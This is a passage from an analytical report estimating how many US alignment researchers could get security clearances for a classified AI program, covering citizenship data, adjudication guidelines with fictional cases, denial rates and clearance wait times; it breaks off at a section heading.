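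Some of the others are there only temporarily. MATS's guidance for applicants to an earlier cohort mentions candidates who need a J-1 visa to come to the United States. The J-1 is an exchange visitor visa with no direct path to a green card or citizenship.

MATS evidently collects more data than it publishes. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* analyzes recent applicants by gender and race, but not by citizenship or country. Those applicants include the roughly 2,200 people who applied for about 120 places in summer 2026.

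The published results of the one sizable survey of the field also contain no breakdown by citizenship. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers on demographics, personality and opinions, collected for AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. A citizenship breakdown of that sample would have been a good start, since it is about a fifth of McAleese's technical total.

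### What figures for AI researchers in general can show

Much better data exist for AI researchers as a whole, but all of it measures something other than citizenship.

The most commonly quoted figures are based on birthplace. According to *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a survey report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, half of the US AI workforce and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs were born in other countries. The share barred from a clearance for lack of citizenship is smaller, because some of the foreign-born have become US citizens.

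The National Academies report that in 2021, among foreign-born people in the United States with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 19 percent were permanent residents and 15 percent were on temporary visas. The remaining two-thirds or so were presumably naturalized citizens, though the Academies don't give that figure. If the same proportions held for AI, half of the workforce would be citizens by birth and about a third would be naturalized, so about 83 percent could apply for clearances.

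That is almost certainly too high for alignment research. The Academies' figures cover people of all ages, including those who arrived as children or have lived in the United States for thirty years. By McAleese's numbers, technical AI safety doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so many of its members are recent graduates. A foreign student normally has to finish a degree, find an employer willing to sponsor a green card, wait for it, and then wait again before applying for citizenship. The share of foreign-born graduates on temporary visas had also risen from 5 percent to 15 percent by 2021.

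Other figures are based on where researchers studied. For the Global AI Talent Tracker, published by its think tank MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute sampled 675 authors whose papers the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2019. The conference accepted about one in five submissions. The institute treated the country where each author had earned an undergraduate degree as the author's country of origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to this sample in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* and called the method "a rough proxy".

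In 2019, 59 percent of the 675 authors worked at American institutions. Of those, 31 percent had earned their undergraduate degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, 11 percent in India and 11 percent in Europe, so about 70 percent had earned it abroad. A similar figure, attributed in July 2023 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The two figures do not independently confirm a citizenship share, because "foreign-born or foreign-educated" includes an American with a master's degree from Oxford and a naturalized professor who left Beijing in 1995.

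Using the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for citizenship produces errors in both directions. It counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio as American, and an American who went to McGill as Canadian. It also counts everyone who came to the US for graduate school and later naturalized as foreign, which is a more common error than misclassifying Americans who went to college abroad. On balance, the proxy probably understates the number of US citizens.

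NeurIPS authors are also a different population from alignment researchers. They work on every branch of machine learning, many are academics, and all have published. Alignment research developed largely in English-language forums and a few American and British institutions, so it probably draws a smaller share of its people from China and a larger share from Britain, Canada and Australia, though nobody has measured this. The difference in nationalities would matter a good deal for limited access authorizations, but much less for clearances.

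The sample is also old. When the institute repeated the study with authors from 2022, nearly half had studied in China, and American institutions' share of authors had fallen to 42 percent.

Several studies measure whether foreign researchers stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were then working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* covers a wider population. Of 44,450 temporary visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 (73 percent) were still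 in the country in 2023.

Advocates of open immigration reasonably cite such numbers as a success. The numbers don't show how many of the people who stayed could be cleared, because that depends on their current legal status. All 87 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found could be green-card holders, in which case none could be cleared. Some of the professors among them have probably naturalized, since they were far enough into their careers.

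CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a survey of 254 people with doctorates in AI, comes closer to the legal question. Among noncitizens working in the United States, 74 percent planned to apply for "permanent residency or citizenship" when eligible. The figure reflects plans and does not separate green cards from citizenship.

Visa filings are the most recent data, and they come from the relevant developers. Business Today, citing a Business Insider analysis of federal labor data, gives the number of certified applications for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, in the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's applications rose from 10 to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, while Google's fell by 64 percent. Over the same period, registrations for the national H-1B lottery dropped from about 344,000 to 211,600.

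These filings show that two of the leading developers were hiring more foreigners when much of the industry was hiring fewer. They don't show how many foreigners work there, because they cover only one quarter's applications. Companies need these applications for renewals and for people who switch employers, as well as for new arrivals. One application can cover several workers, and a certified application does not guarantee a visa. Anthropic's 59 filings also cover every kind of job in the company, from sales to chip engineering. The data leave out people on other permits, such as the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, the work permission that foreign students get after graduation, and the visa that Canadians and Mexicans can use under the North American trade agreement. Researchers whom frontier laboratories compete to hire may well have one of these permits instead.

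### A range for the share of US citizens

The three estimates below start from different evidence, and each needs at least one assumption that nobody has tested.

| Estimate | Evidence it starts from | Assumptions added | US citizens among alignment researchers in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First degrees of NeurIPS authors at US institutions | Nine in ten of those with an American degree are citizens, and one in six of the others | 40% |
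| Middle | MATS fellows | "International" means not a US citizen; 90% of the American fellows and 70% of the others end up working in the US | 55% |
| High | Birthplaces of the US AI workforce | Half are foreign-born, and 40% of those have naturalized | 70% |

The low estimate is about 40 percent, made up of 28 percent from the group with American degrees and about 12 percent from the rest. The 12 percent rests on a deliberately cautious guess that one in six of the foreign-educated are citizens, whether they naturalized or were Americans all along. If the true proportion were one in three, the total would be about 50 percent. The low estimate fits a field that resembles elite machine learning in general, with many recent doctoral graduates from abroad. It may describe university groups better than the rest of the field, because so many graduate students in AI are foreign.

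The middle estimate of 55 percent is based on a hypothetical group of 100 MATS fellows, half of them American. If 45 of the Americans and 35 of the others settle in the United States, 45 of those 80 people, or 56 percent, are citizens. The 70 percent rate assumed for foreigners is close to the 73 percent of temporary visa holders who were still in the country several years after graduating. However, those graduates had already moved to the United States, and some MATS fellows never do. If only half of the international fellows settled there, the share of citizens would rise to 64 percent. The large developers' recruitment of experienced people worldwide would lower the share. MATS's intake of newcomers doesn't reflect that recruitment, and the developers' visa filings suggest that they were doing more of it in 2026. Because these adjustments would move the figure in opposite directions, 55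 percent is a reasonable estimate.

The high figure assumes that half of the researchers are American by birth and another fifth have naturalized. That means 40 percent of the foreign-born researchers have naturalized, well below the two-thirds implied by the National Academies' numbers, to allow for how young the field is. A figure much above 70 percent would require alignment researchers either to naturalize about as often as foreign-born scientists and engineers of all ages or to be American-born much more often than the AI workforce as a whole. The second is possible, since small nonprofits find it harder to sponsor visas than large companies do, but there's no other evidence for it.

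The middle share could easily be off by ten points in either direction, and it may vary widely between organizations. Employers could quickly replace most of this guesswork, because every new employee in the United States has to state on a federal form, the I-9, whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anthropic, OpenAI and the larger nonprofits therefore already have this information for their own staff, and could publish totals without naming anyone.

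## US citizens who could be refused, and those who would decline

If about 55 percent of the roughly 460 alignment researchers in the United States are citizens, some 250 people could apply for a clearance. Officials would refuse some of them, and others would not want the job.

### How adjudicators decide

All federal agencies use ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), to decide who gets Secret and Top Secret clearances and access to SCI and Restricted Data. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of computer systems.

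For each guideline, the directive lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may offset the concern. Adjudicators weigh these without a scoring system and consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the applicant's age at the time, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them. One serious problem or several small ones can be enough for a refusal. Because adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the applicant, they can refuse someone who has done nothing wrong.

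Few alignment researchers would have trouble with the guideline on finances, which mostly concerns unpaid debts and taxes. Unexplained wealth is also a warning sign because it could be payment for spying, but a researcher who sold shares in an AI company can show where her money came from. Someone who never paid tax on cryptocurrency gains would have a harder time.

The foreign preference guideline counts a second citizenship against an American only if it conflicts with US interests or the person has hidden it. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the revision of this guideline the only major change from the 2005 criteria. A Canadian-American who votes in Canadian elections would probably pass if she disclosed her Canadian passport when required and used her American one at the US border.

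The guideline on outside activities could cause more trouble. Paid or volunteer service to a foreign government, organization or individual can disqualify an applicant. So can service to any organization, American or foreign, that analyzes or publishes material on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. A researcher who advises Britain's AI Security Institute, mentors MATS fellows from abroad and writes for an AI policy nonprofit might have to explain all three activities. She could still get a clearance if a security office found no conflict or if she gave up the activities, but that would mean losing much of her professional life.

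### A naturalized citizen with parents in China

Lin, a hypothetical interpretability researcher, grew up in Chengdu, came to California for a doctorate in 2014 and became a US citizen in 2025. Her parents, retired schoolteachers, still live in Chengdu. She calls them every week, visits every other year and owns a share of their apartment. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so she lost her Chinese citizenship when she naturalized, and foreign preference is not an issue.

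Lin could be refused a clearance because of foreign influence. Adjudicators must consider whether her contact with her parents creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. They must also consider the country, including whether it targets Americans to obtain secrets. China does, and it would badly want the weights of a frontier model. Lin's share of the apartment could also count against her if it is substantial enough for someone to use it to pressure her.

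She can't argue that the contact is casual, but she can argue that her parents hold no official position and so are unlikely to force her to choose between their interests and those of the United States. She has a husband, a child, a house and eleven years of work in California, and her share of the apartment is worth little compared with what she owns there. Even so, judges in contested Defense Department cases have placed a very heavy burden on applicants with close family in hostile countries.

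Foreign family ties don't always lead to a refusal. When the Department of Defense (2017) challenged an applicant over ties to Afghanistan, the applicant asked for a hearing and won eligibility for access to sensitive information. However, the case concerned a position of trust rather than a clearance, and the Afghan government was then an American partner.

Lin might well get a Secret clearance. She is less likely to get SCI access, and might get it only as a recorded exception. If her father were instead a working professor at a university that does military research, adjudicators would probably refuse her both. Her case would probably also take a long time. Among intelligence agency cases that took more than a year, foreign influence was the most common single cause of delay, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*.

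Many people born in the United States would face similar questions. Henderson (2019), who writes for clearance applicants, notes that the foreign influence guideline also affects the children of immigrants and people who marry or live with a foreigner. The guideline covers professional associates too. Since nearly half of the alignment researchers in the United States may be foreign nationals, almost every American in the field has close foreign colleagues, and some live with them.

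### A US-born researcher who used drugs last year

Ross, who is also fictional, grew up in Ohio and tests unreleased models for a nonprofit in Berkeley. Last year he bought cannabis at a licensed shop and used it most weekends. He also went to a retreat in the Netherlands, where truffles containing the psychedelic psilocybin are legal, and took some.

State law does not help him, because the guideline covers every substance that federal law controls. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to pursue a less strict federal category for cannabis, but the guideline would still cover recreational use. The Dutch trip also raises a problem under the personal conduct guideline, because adjudicators may worry that someone could blackmail an American for doing something abroad that is legal there but illegal at home.

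Under a 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment, agencies may not clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. No official can waive this rule. Neither the law nor the directive sets a length of time after which someone stops being a current user.

If Ross has stopped, adjudicators can weigh his past use against facts in his favor, such as that he admits it, has stayed away from drugs and the people he took them with, and has signed a statement that any further use is grounds for revoking his clearance. In December 2021 the director of national intelligence advised agencies that past recreational cannabis use is relevant but does not decide a case.

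Agencies still differ a good deal in how they treat past drug use. The Institute for Law & AI consulted experts for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside AI specialists into government during a crisis. Some of them said that certain agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may disregard use from several years ago. Agencies sometimes grant waivers to people they badly need, but without consistent standards. One agency could therefore grant Ross a clearance even if a different agency had refused him.

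His honesty would matter at least as much as his drug use. ClearanceJobs reported on 627 Defense Department clearance appeals and found that drug-related denials usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use or said they meant to continue. If Ross stopped months ago, discloses everything and commits to abstaining, he has a good chance, although he may have to wait until more time has passed. If he tells the investigator that he'll still use cannabis on weekends, he will almost certainly fail.

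The Defense Department can also grant a conditional clearance, with extra safeguards, in some cases where it would otherwise refuse. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (2026), an article for the job board ClearedJobs.Net, reports that this option covers five guidelines, including drug involvement but not foreign influence. Ross, who broke federal law, therefore has an option that Lin does not. He also has more control over his problem, because he can stop using drugs and she can't do much about where her parents live.

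### How often the government refuses people

The government does not publish an overall refusal rate. The table gives the most recent figures for the Defense Department and the last ones for named intelligence agencies, taken from Jones and from ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. A denial refuses a new applicant, and a revocation removes an existing clearance.

| Agency and fiscal year | Denials | Revocations | Number of cases |
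|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's main adjudications facility, 2021 | 1,810 denials and revocations together (0.22%) | Included in the denials column | 836,461, including decisions on job suitability and credentials |
| CIA, 2015 | 8.5% | 0.5% | Not published |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, 2015 | 7.0% | 0.6% | Not published |
| NSA, 2015 | 6.1% | 2.3% | Not published |
| National Reconnaissance Office, 2015 | 4.7% | 1.0% | Not published |
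| FBI, 2015 | 0.1% | 2.0% | Not published |
| State Department, 2015 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Not published |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 2015 | 0.0% | 0.5% | Not published |

The Defense Department facility matters most for contractors. It made 89 percent of the federal government's eligibility decisions in fiscal year 2020, according to DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021). Its 0.22 percent refusal rate understates the rate for new applicants, because the caseload also includes renewals, incident reports and decisions unrelated to clearances.

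Older data give a rough upper limit on the denial rate for new applicants. From fiscal 2016 to 2019 the department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021). In fiscal 2020 the facility decided 614,101 new cases at the two investigation levels used for Secret and Top Secret clearances. If all 5,657 decisions had involved new applicants, the rate would have been about 0.9 percent. The two figures cover different years, but the true rate for ordinary defense work is probably below 1 percent.

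More people face possible denial or revocation than these figures suggest. In fiscal 2021 the facility sent about 16,380 preliminary letters of intent to deny or revoke, about 2 percent of its caseload, and about 1,744 final letters. Some recipients presumably answered the concerns, while others may have left their jobs or still been waiting for a decision. The facility did not say how many were in each group.

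Intelligence agencies appear to refuse a far larger share of applicants. The NSA denied 9.2 percent in fiscal 2014, the highest reported rate that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Part of the gap between agencies comes from how they count denials. ODNI says the FBI and the State Department may drop applicants during an earlier suitability review and don't count them as denied.

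Newer figures are scarce. In the fiscal 2017 report, ODNI gave denial rates from zero to 5.9 percent for ten agencies but did not name them. Officials blacked out the rates in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). A DCSA fact sheet (2025) lists about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal 2025 but not how many ended in refusal. The unpublished data may also be unreliable. Jones reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked 305 clearance statistics for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete.

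A classified AI program that used SCI would probably vet people more like the CIA or NSA than like an ordinary defense contractor. Of 486 contractor employees whom the Defense Department denied clearances in 2017, 378 had financial problems, 66 had used drugs and 33 had foreign influence concerns, according to Jones, with some people in more than one group. Alignment researchers probably have fewer debts and more foreign ties than the usual applicants, and more of those in the San Francisco area have probably used drugs recently. A reasonable guess is that 5 to 15 percent of the citizens who apply would be refused.

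That rate leaves out people who never apply, and nobody counts them. Some expect to fail, some withdraw when they see the questionnaire, and some never find a sponsor because employers prefer candidates with simpler histories. The Institute for Law & AI warns that drug standards may deter people as well as disqualify them, especially in places like Silicon Valley.

### What a cleared job costs the researcher

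Ross and Lin might decide that a clearance isn't worth having. Alignment researchers build their reputations by publishing, often within weeks of getting a result. People with SCI access sign a lifelong agreement to submit writing that may draw on the classified material for government review before they show it to anyone without clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. A researcher who left the program for a university might need approval to publish a paper about deception in open-weight models.

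Clearance holders must generally report private trips abroad in advance and get approval for them. They must also report close, continuing relationships with foreigners. Lin would need approval to visit her parents, and Ross might have to report a new girlfriend from Toronto.

The CIA and NSA use polygraph tests, and a program run by an intelligence agency probably would too. Refusing a required polygraph normally ends an application. Officials are not allowed to reject an applicant solely because of the examiner's reading of the charts, but they can act on anything the applicant admits during the test.

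How much money a researcher would give up depends heavily on the employer. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading developers pay experienced researchers. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect a company in which they own shares, unless they sell the shares or get a waiver. Researchers who leave an AI company normally lose any unvested shares. The Institute for Law & AI expects people to be reluctant to sell their holdings for a short period of government service.

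Contractors' employees are generally exempt from those conflict-of-interest rules. In the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expected, researchers could stay on a company's payroll and perhaps keep their shares. A program that required them to become civil servants would probably recruit far fewer of them.

### How many would accept

No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers whether they would work in a classified, military or intelligence program. The published results of AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers don't answer the question.

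The best available evidence on who would decline comes from protests by technology workers, most of whom did not work on safety. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google then let the contract lapse. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In February 2026 several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

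These numbers are weak evidence of how many people would decline a safety job. Signing a letter is easier than turning down work, and many people who object to military AI never sign anything. The 2026 letter concerned particular uses of AI, so someone could sign it and still want to help make a classified model controllable.

Some safety researchers have chosen government work. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known people in the field, joined the US AI Safety Institute as head of safety in 2024. But the institute is a civilian testing body, which is much easier to join than a weapons or intelligence program.

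Researchers' decisions to join would probably depend on whether they thought they could influence the program from inside. Those who expect it to go ahead anyway have a strong reason to take part, since a mistake with a powerful model could harm everyone, but those who think it will speed up an arms race, or that commanders will ignore safety findings, have reason to decline.

Some would also refuse to give up the right to speak publicly. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy, and he kept the shares.

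### Would safety advocates be kept out?

Kokotajlo later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with four co-authors. In this scenario, the Defense Department requires clearances for everyone who works on the leading company's models. Most of the staff get them, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs. The safety sympathizers lose theirs because they might become whistleblowers. This is one step in a longer story, and the scenario does not argue for it in detail.

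The guidelines give little basis for denying people clearances because of their opinions. The allegiance guideline covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism and sedition, as well as sympathy with groups that use violence or other illegal means against the government. It does not cover signing a petition to pause AI development. Federal law also forbids agencies from using clearance decisions to punish people who report wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general.

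Under the guidelines on personal conduct and protected information, adjudicators can hold a broken promise to an employer or a leak of a company's confidential information against an applicant, even if no government secret was involved. A researcher who gave internal documents to a journalist because she thought a model was dangerous could therefore be refused a clearance.

Even Aschenbrenner might have to answer questions on this point, because OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over what it called a leak. He says he shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

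The directive also omits political opinion from the grounds on which officials may not discriminate, which include race, religion, sex and national origin. It gives applicants no new right to sue, and courts have long been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions.

Recent presidential actions support the scenario more strongly than anything in the guidelines. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several political opponents and of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In April he revoked the clearance of Christopher Krebs, who had said the 2020 election was secure while he was head of the government's cybersecurity agency. He also suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne,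 so some people lost access because they worked with Krebs. In December a federal judge blocked the action against Zaid.

Most of these people were prominent critics or former officials rather than working scientists. The closest precedent for a scientist is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore his clearance after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. The commission's majority said it based the decision on his character and associations, not his policy views. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022 because the process was unfair.

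A program that wanted to avoid safety advocates would rarely need to deny them clearances. Its managers could decline to sponsor them, or sponsor them and then decide that their work did not require access to the most sensitive results. Applicants who are denied a clearance can usually see the reasons and appeal, but people who are never sponsored have no decision to appeal. A program could lose its most critical safety researchers this way, and the denial statistics would not include them.

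## How long clearance takes, and what a hiring surge would do

Researchers who want the job and would pass vetting still have to wait for a decision. In September 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations, told contractors that an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197 days. Other official 2026 figures for Top Secret cases are 146, 82 and 60 days. These figures measure different things, and a classified AI program that worked through contractors would have to plan around the 243-day average.

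### The wait for contractors' employees

If AI companies joined a program through contracts, as Aschenbrenner expected, their researchers would go through the industrial process behind the 243-day figure. ClearanceJobs reported that initiation, in which the employer and the agency prepare the application and send it to investigators, took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. For a Secret clearance, the same stages took 21, 59 and 117 days. DCSA presented the figures to NISPPAC, the advisory committee on classified work by private companies, at a meeting that ExecutiveGov dates to September 2.

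At both levels, applicants spent longer waiting for officials to weigh the findings than for investigators to collect them, so faster investigations would shorten the wait by less than half. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported in June that DCSA was using AI to make very small decisions and pass them up to a person. No published average shows the effect yet. Even if investigations took no time, a contractor's employee would wait nearly five months for a Top Secret clearance at the current speed of initiation and adjudication.

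It isn't clear why adjudication is so slow. At the committee's March meeting, an industry member, LaToya Coleman, asked DCSA for the causes of the rising times and a plan to deal with them (NISPPAC, 2026). No public explanation seems to have followed.

### Why the official figures disagree

The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, publishes government-wide figures in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The latest one covers April to June 2026, the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The council does not appear to have published anything for the fourth quarter, which ended on September 30.

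The figures differ partly because they average different groups. The 243-day figure covers employees of defense contractors. The council's figures for the whole process cover federal staff, military personnel and contractors at all agencies, and its "high risk" category includes some public trust jobs that don't involve classified information.

The figures also cover different stages. The council reported that DCSA's investigations for Top Secret-level cases took 67 days, not counting initiation and adjudication, and projected 146 days for the whole process.

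Averaging methods also differ. Since 2004 the government has usually reported the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. If nine cases take 100 days and one takes 500, the average is 100 days for the fastest 90 percent and 140 for all ten. The council began switching to all cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and counting all cases raises the 67-day figure to 82. DCSA's 243-day figure also covers all cases.

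| Days for a Top Secret-level case | Who | Stage | Cases averaged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | Contractors' employees | Whole process | All | ClearanceJobs |
| 146 (projected) | All agencies | Whole process | Fastest 90% | Performance Accountability Council |
| 97 | Contractors' employees | Investigation | All | ClearanceJobs |
| 82 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | All | Performance Accountability Council |
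| 67 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | Fastest 90% | Performance Accountability Council |

The change of method makes it hard to tell whether the wait is growing. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that contractors' employees waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in October to December 2025, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. For Top Secret-level investigations in the spring, the average of all cases was about 22 percent above the average of the fastest 90 percent. If the same gap applied to the whole process, the 227 days would have been roughly 275 under the new method, and the later figure of 243 would mean the wait had shortened. A similar adjustment raises the 156 days for Secret to about 180, so the Secret wait probably did grow.

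Some of the published figures conflict for no clear reason. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60 days where the main report for the same quarter gives 67. In its previous report, the Council announced that Top Secret-level investigations took 57 days "by the end of the quarter", the fastest in over a decade, but the next report gave 90 days for that quarter. The 57 days may have described only the quarter's last weeks.

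Older figures are less accurate. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the audit of fiscal 2024 clearance data that Jones cited, found that 36 of the 42 statistics on processing times were inaccurate, a third of the 42 by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors arose because DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately for each stage, when it should have dropped the slowest tenth overall and used the remaining cases to average every stage. This made each average too low. For one agency, the average initiation time should have been 36 days rather than 28. The error affected 95 percent of the government's clearances from 2020 to 2024.

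The seven agencies in the sample were not chosen to represent the whole government, and DCSA says it corrected its method from the start of fiscal 2025, before any of the figures in the table. The auditors also found that officials did not count the time an applicant spends filling in or correcting the questionnaire, which can add up to 15 days. The government planned to start counting those days in fiscal 2026, but it isn't clear whether the 243-day figure includes them.

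### The backlog

DCSA had about 259,000 investigations pending in late fiscal 2024, about 203,000 by the middle of 2025, and 98,000 in January 2026. The Performance Accountability Council credited the decline to DCSA's efforts to work more efficiently. The government also cut its workforce in 2025, which may have reduced demand, but nobody has published how much each contributed.

IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* reported that DCSA's acting director called the agency's recent progress "fragile" at a House hearing in February. In the spring the council still expected the backlog to end the fiscal year below 100,000, but by the third quarter it had passed 152,000.

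One cause is continuous vetting, the automated record checks that now run on people who already hold clearances. When a check turns up an arrest or a large debt, investigators may have to follow up. These follow-up cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also sent in far more requests to vet new hires, seasonal staff and people moving into more sensitive jobs.

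The council's main report shows only 121,000 pending cases for the same quarter. It may leave out the 27,000 follow-up cases, which would reduce the 152,000 total to 125,000, but the council doesn't explain the difference.

Investigations kept getting faster while the backlog rose, probably because a longer queue takes months to have an effect. The council warns that the larger backlog could slow investigations in later quarters. DCSA's computer system is another risk. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, reports that the Defense Department originally planned to finish a new system in 2019, now aims for the end of fiscal 2027 and still lacks a reliable schedule. A program that started hiring in early 2027 could therefore face a wait longer than 243 days.

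### Interim clearances

The usual way around the wait is an interim clearance. Under the industrial security rule, as Jones describes it in *DCSA Processing Times*, officials may grant one only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question. It lasts up to a year unless they extend it, and the holder cannot appeal if officials withdraw it.

Alignment researchers with complicated histories would often fail that test. Ross, who used cannabis and psilocybin last year, would have to disclose it on the questionnaire, and Lin would have to list her parents in Chengdu. Each might eventually get a full clearance, but officials could easily refuse them an interim one, in which case they would have to wait for the full clearance while colleagues with simpler histories started work.

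What an interim clearance covers depends on how the program classifies its models. If it marks the weights as ordinary Top Secret information, a researcher with an interim Top Secret clearance could see them. If it puts them in an SCI compartment, the agency in charge of the compartment decides whether to accept an interim clearance. If Congress passed an AI secrecy law modeled on the one for nuclear weapons, and the access rules followed the nuclear ones, an interim clearance would not be enough. Under the nuclear rules, contractors' employees need a final Secret clearance before they can see any Restricted Data.

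A program might also hesitate to give people with interim clearances access to a model's weights. A spy who copied the weights once would have the whole model, and a full investigation that exposed the spy eight months later would not undo the theft. Managers could more safely let people with interim clearances query the model, so evaluators could begin work while interpretability researchers, who need the weights, waited for full clearances.

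No agency publishes how long interim clearances for contractors take. The closest figure is for preliminary determinations, which allow someone to start a job before the full investigation ends. These took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start this way, based on data from only about half of the agencies. Jones warns employers that permission to start a job is a separate decision from an interim clearance. A new safety researcher could perhaps start within a month and then work on open-weight models for the next seven months while waiting for a clearance.

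A president can go further than the industrial rule does, as Trump did for his new White House staff in 2025.

### Hiring people who already hold clearances

When a cleared person changes jobs, the new organization can accept the earlier decision instead of starting again, which officials call transfer of trust. It works for jobs at the same level or lower. Within the Defense Department, it took one or two days on average in 2026. The council has no reliable average for moves between departments.

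Jones advises employers filling an urgent job to look for someone already cleared instead of sponsoring a newcomer. A program in a hurry would probably do the same. But few alignment researchers hold clearances, so the people it could hire in a week would mostly be machine-learning engineers from defense contractors and the national laboratories. Many could learn the work, but the safety team might spend its first months without anyone who had studied deception in a language model.

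People who already hold a clearance can also face delays when they change jobs. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, which covers about 984,000 contractor employees. At the September meeting, Coleman said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Companies told DCSA that they had no reliable estimate of how long it would take to resolve an alert. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance and an open question about a foreign bank account could wait for months, and the averages for new clearances would not include that delay.

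### What the averages leave out

A person with a Top Secret clearance may also need SCI access, which requires an agency to accept their nomination and brief them on the compartment. Coleman complained in March that the military departments had left inefficiencies in the nomination process unresolved for more than a year. There is no public average for how long this step takes.

ClearanceJobs says many applicants wait six months to a year or longer, partly because of delays in scheduling polygraph tests. The CIA and the NSA can also investigate their own applicants, so DCSA's figures are little help in estimating how long clearance would take for a program run by either agency. The former official who wrote for Homeland Security News Wire says his vetting took about six months when he joined the intelligence community, and that the process can now take much longer.

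A cleared researcher also needs somewhere to work. People may normally read or discuss SCI only in rooms that the government has inspected and accredited, with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. An evaluation team could move into a contractor's or national laboratory's existing accredited office. Interpretability research on a frontier model needs many AI chips, so the program would also have to secure a data center, which could easily take longer than clearing the staff.

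An employer's facility clearance can add to the wait, because the senior manager in charge must also hold a clearance. Large cloud providers already have facility clearances, but a 30-person nonprofit with a British director would need a new leader or a cleared partner. Most safety researchers in the United States work at universities, nonprofits and small companies, so the facility requirement could delay more of them than individual vetting does. DCSA does not seem to publish an average time for facility clearances.

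Budget fights in Congress can interrupt both personal and facility clearances. During the autumn 2025 government shutdown, DCSA said in a *NISP Notification* that it would process background investigations and facility clearances for contractors that supported activities exempt from the shutdown. From November 3, an agency had to confirm that each new personal clearance was necessary for such work. A new AI program would need to be exempt to keep hiring during a shutdown.

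### What 1,000 new applicants would do to the queue

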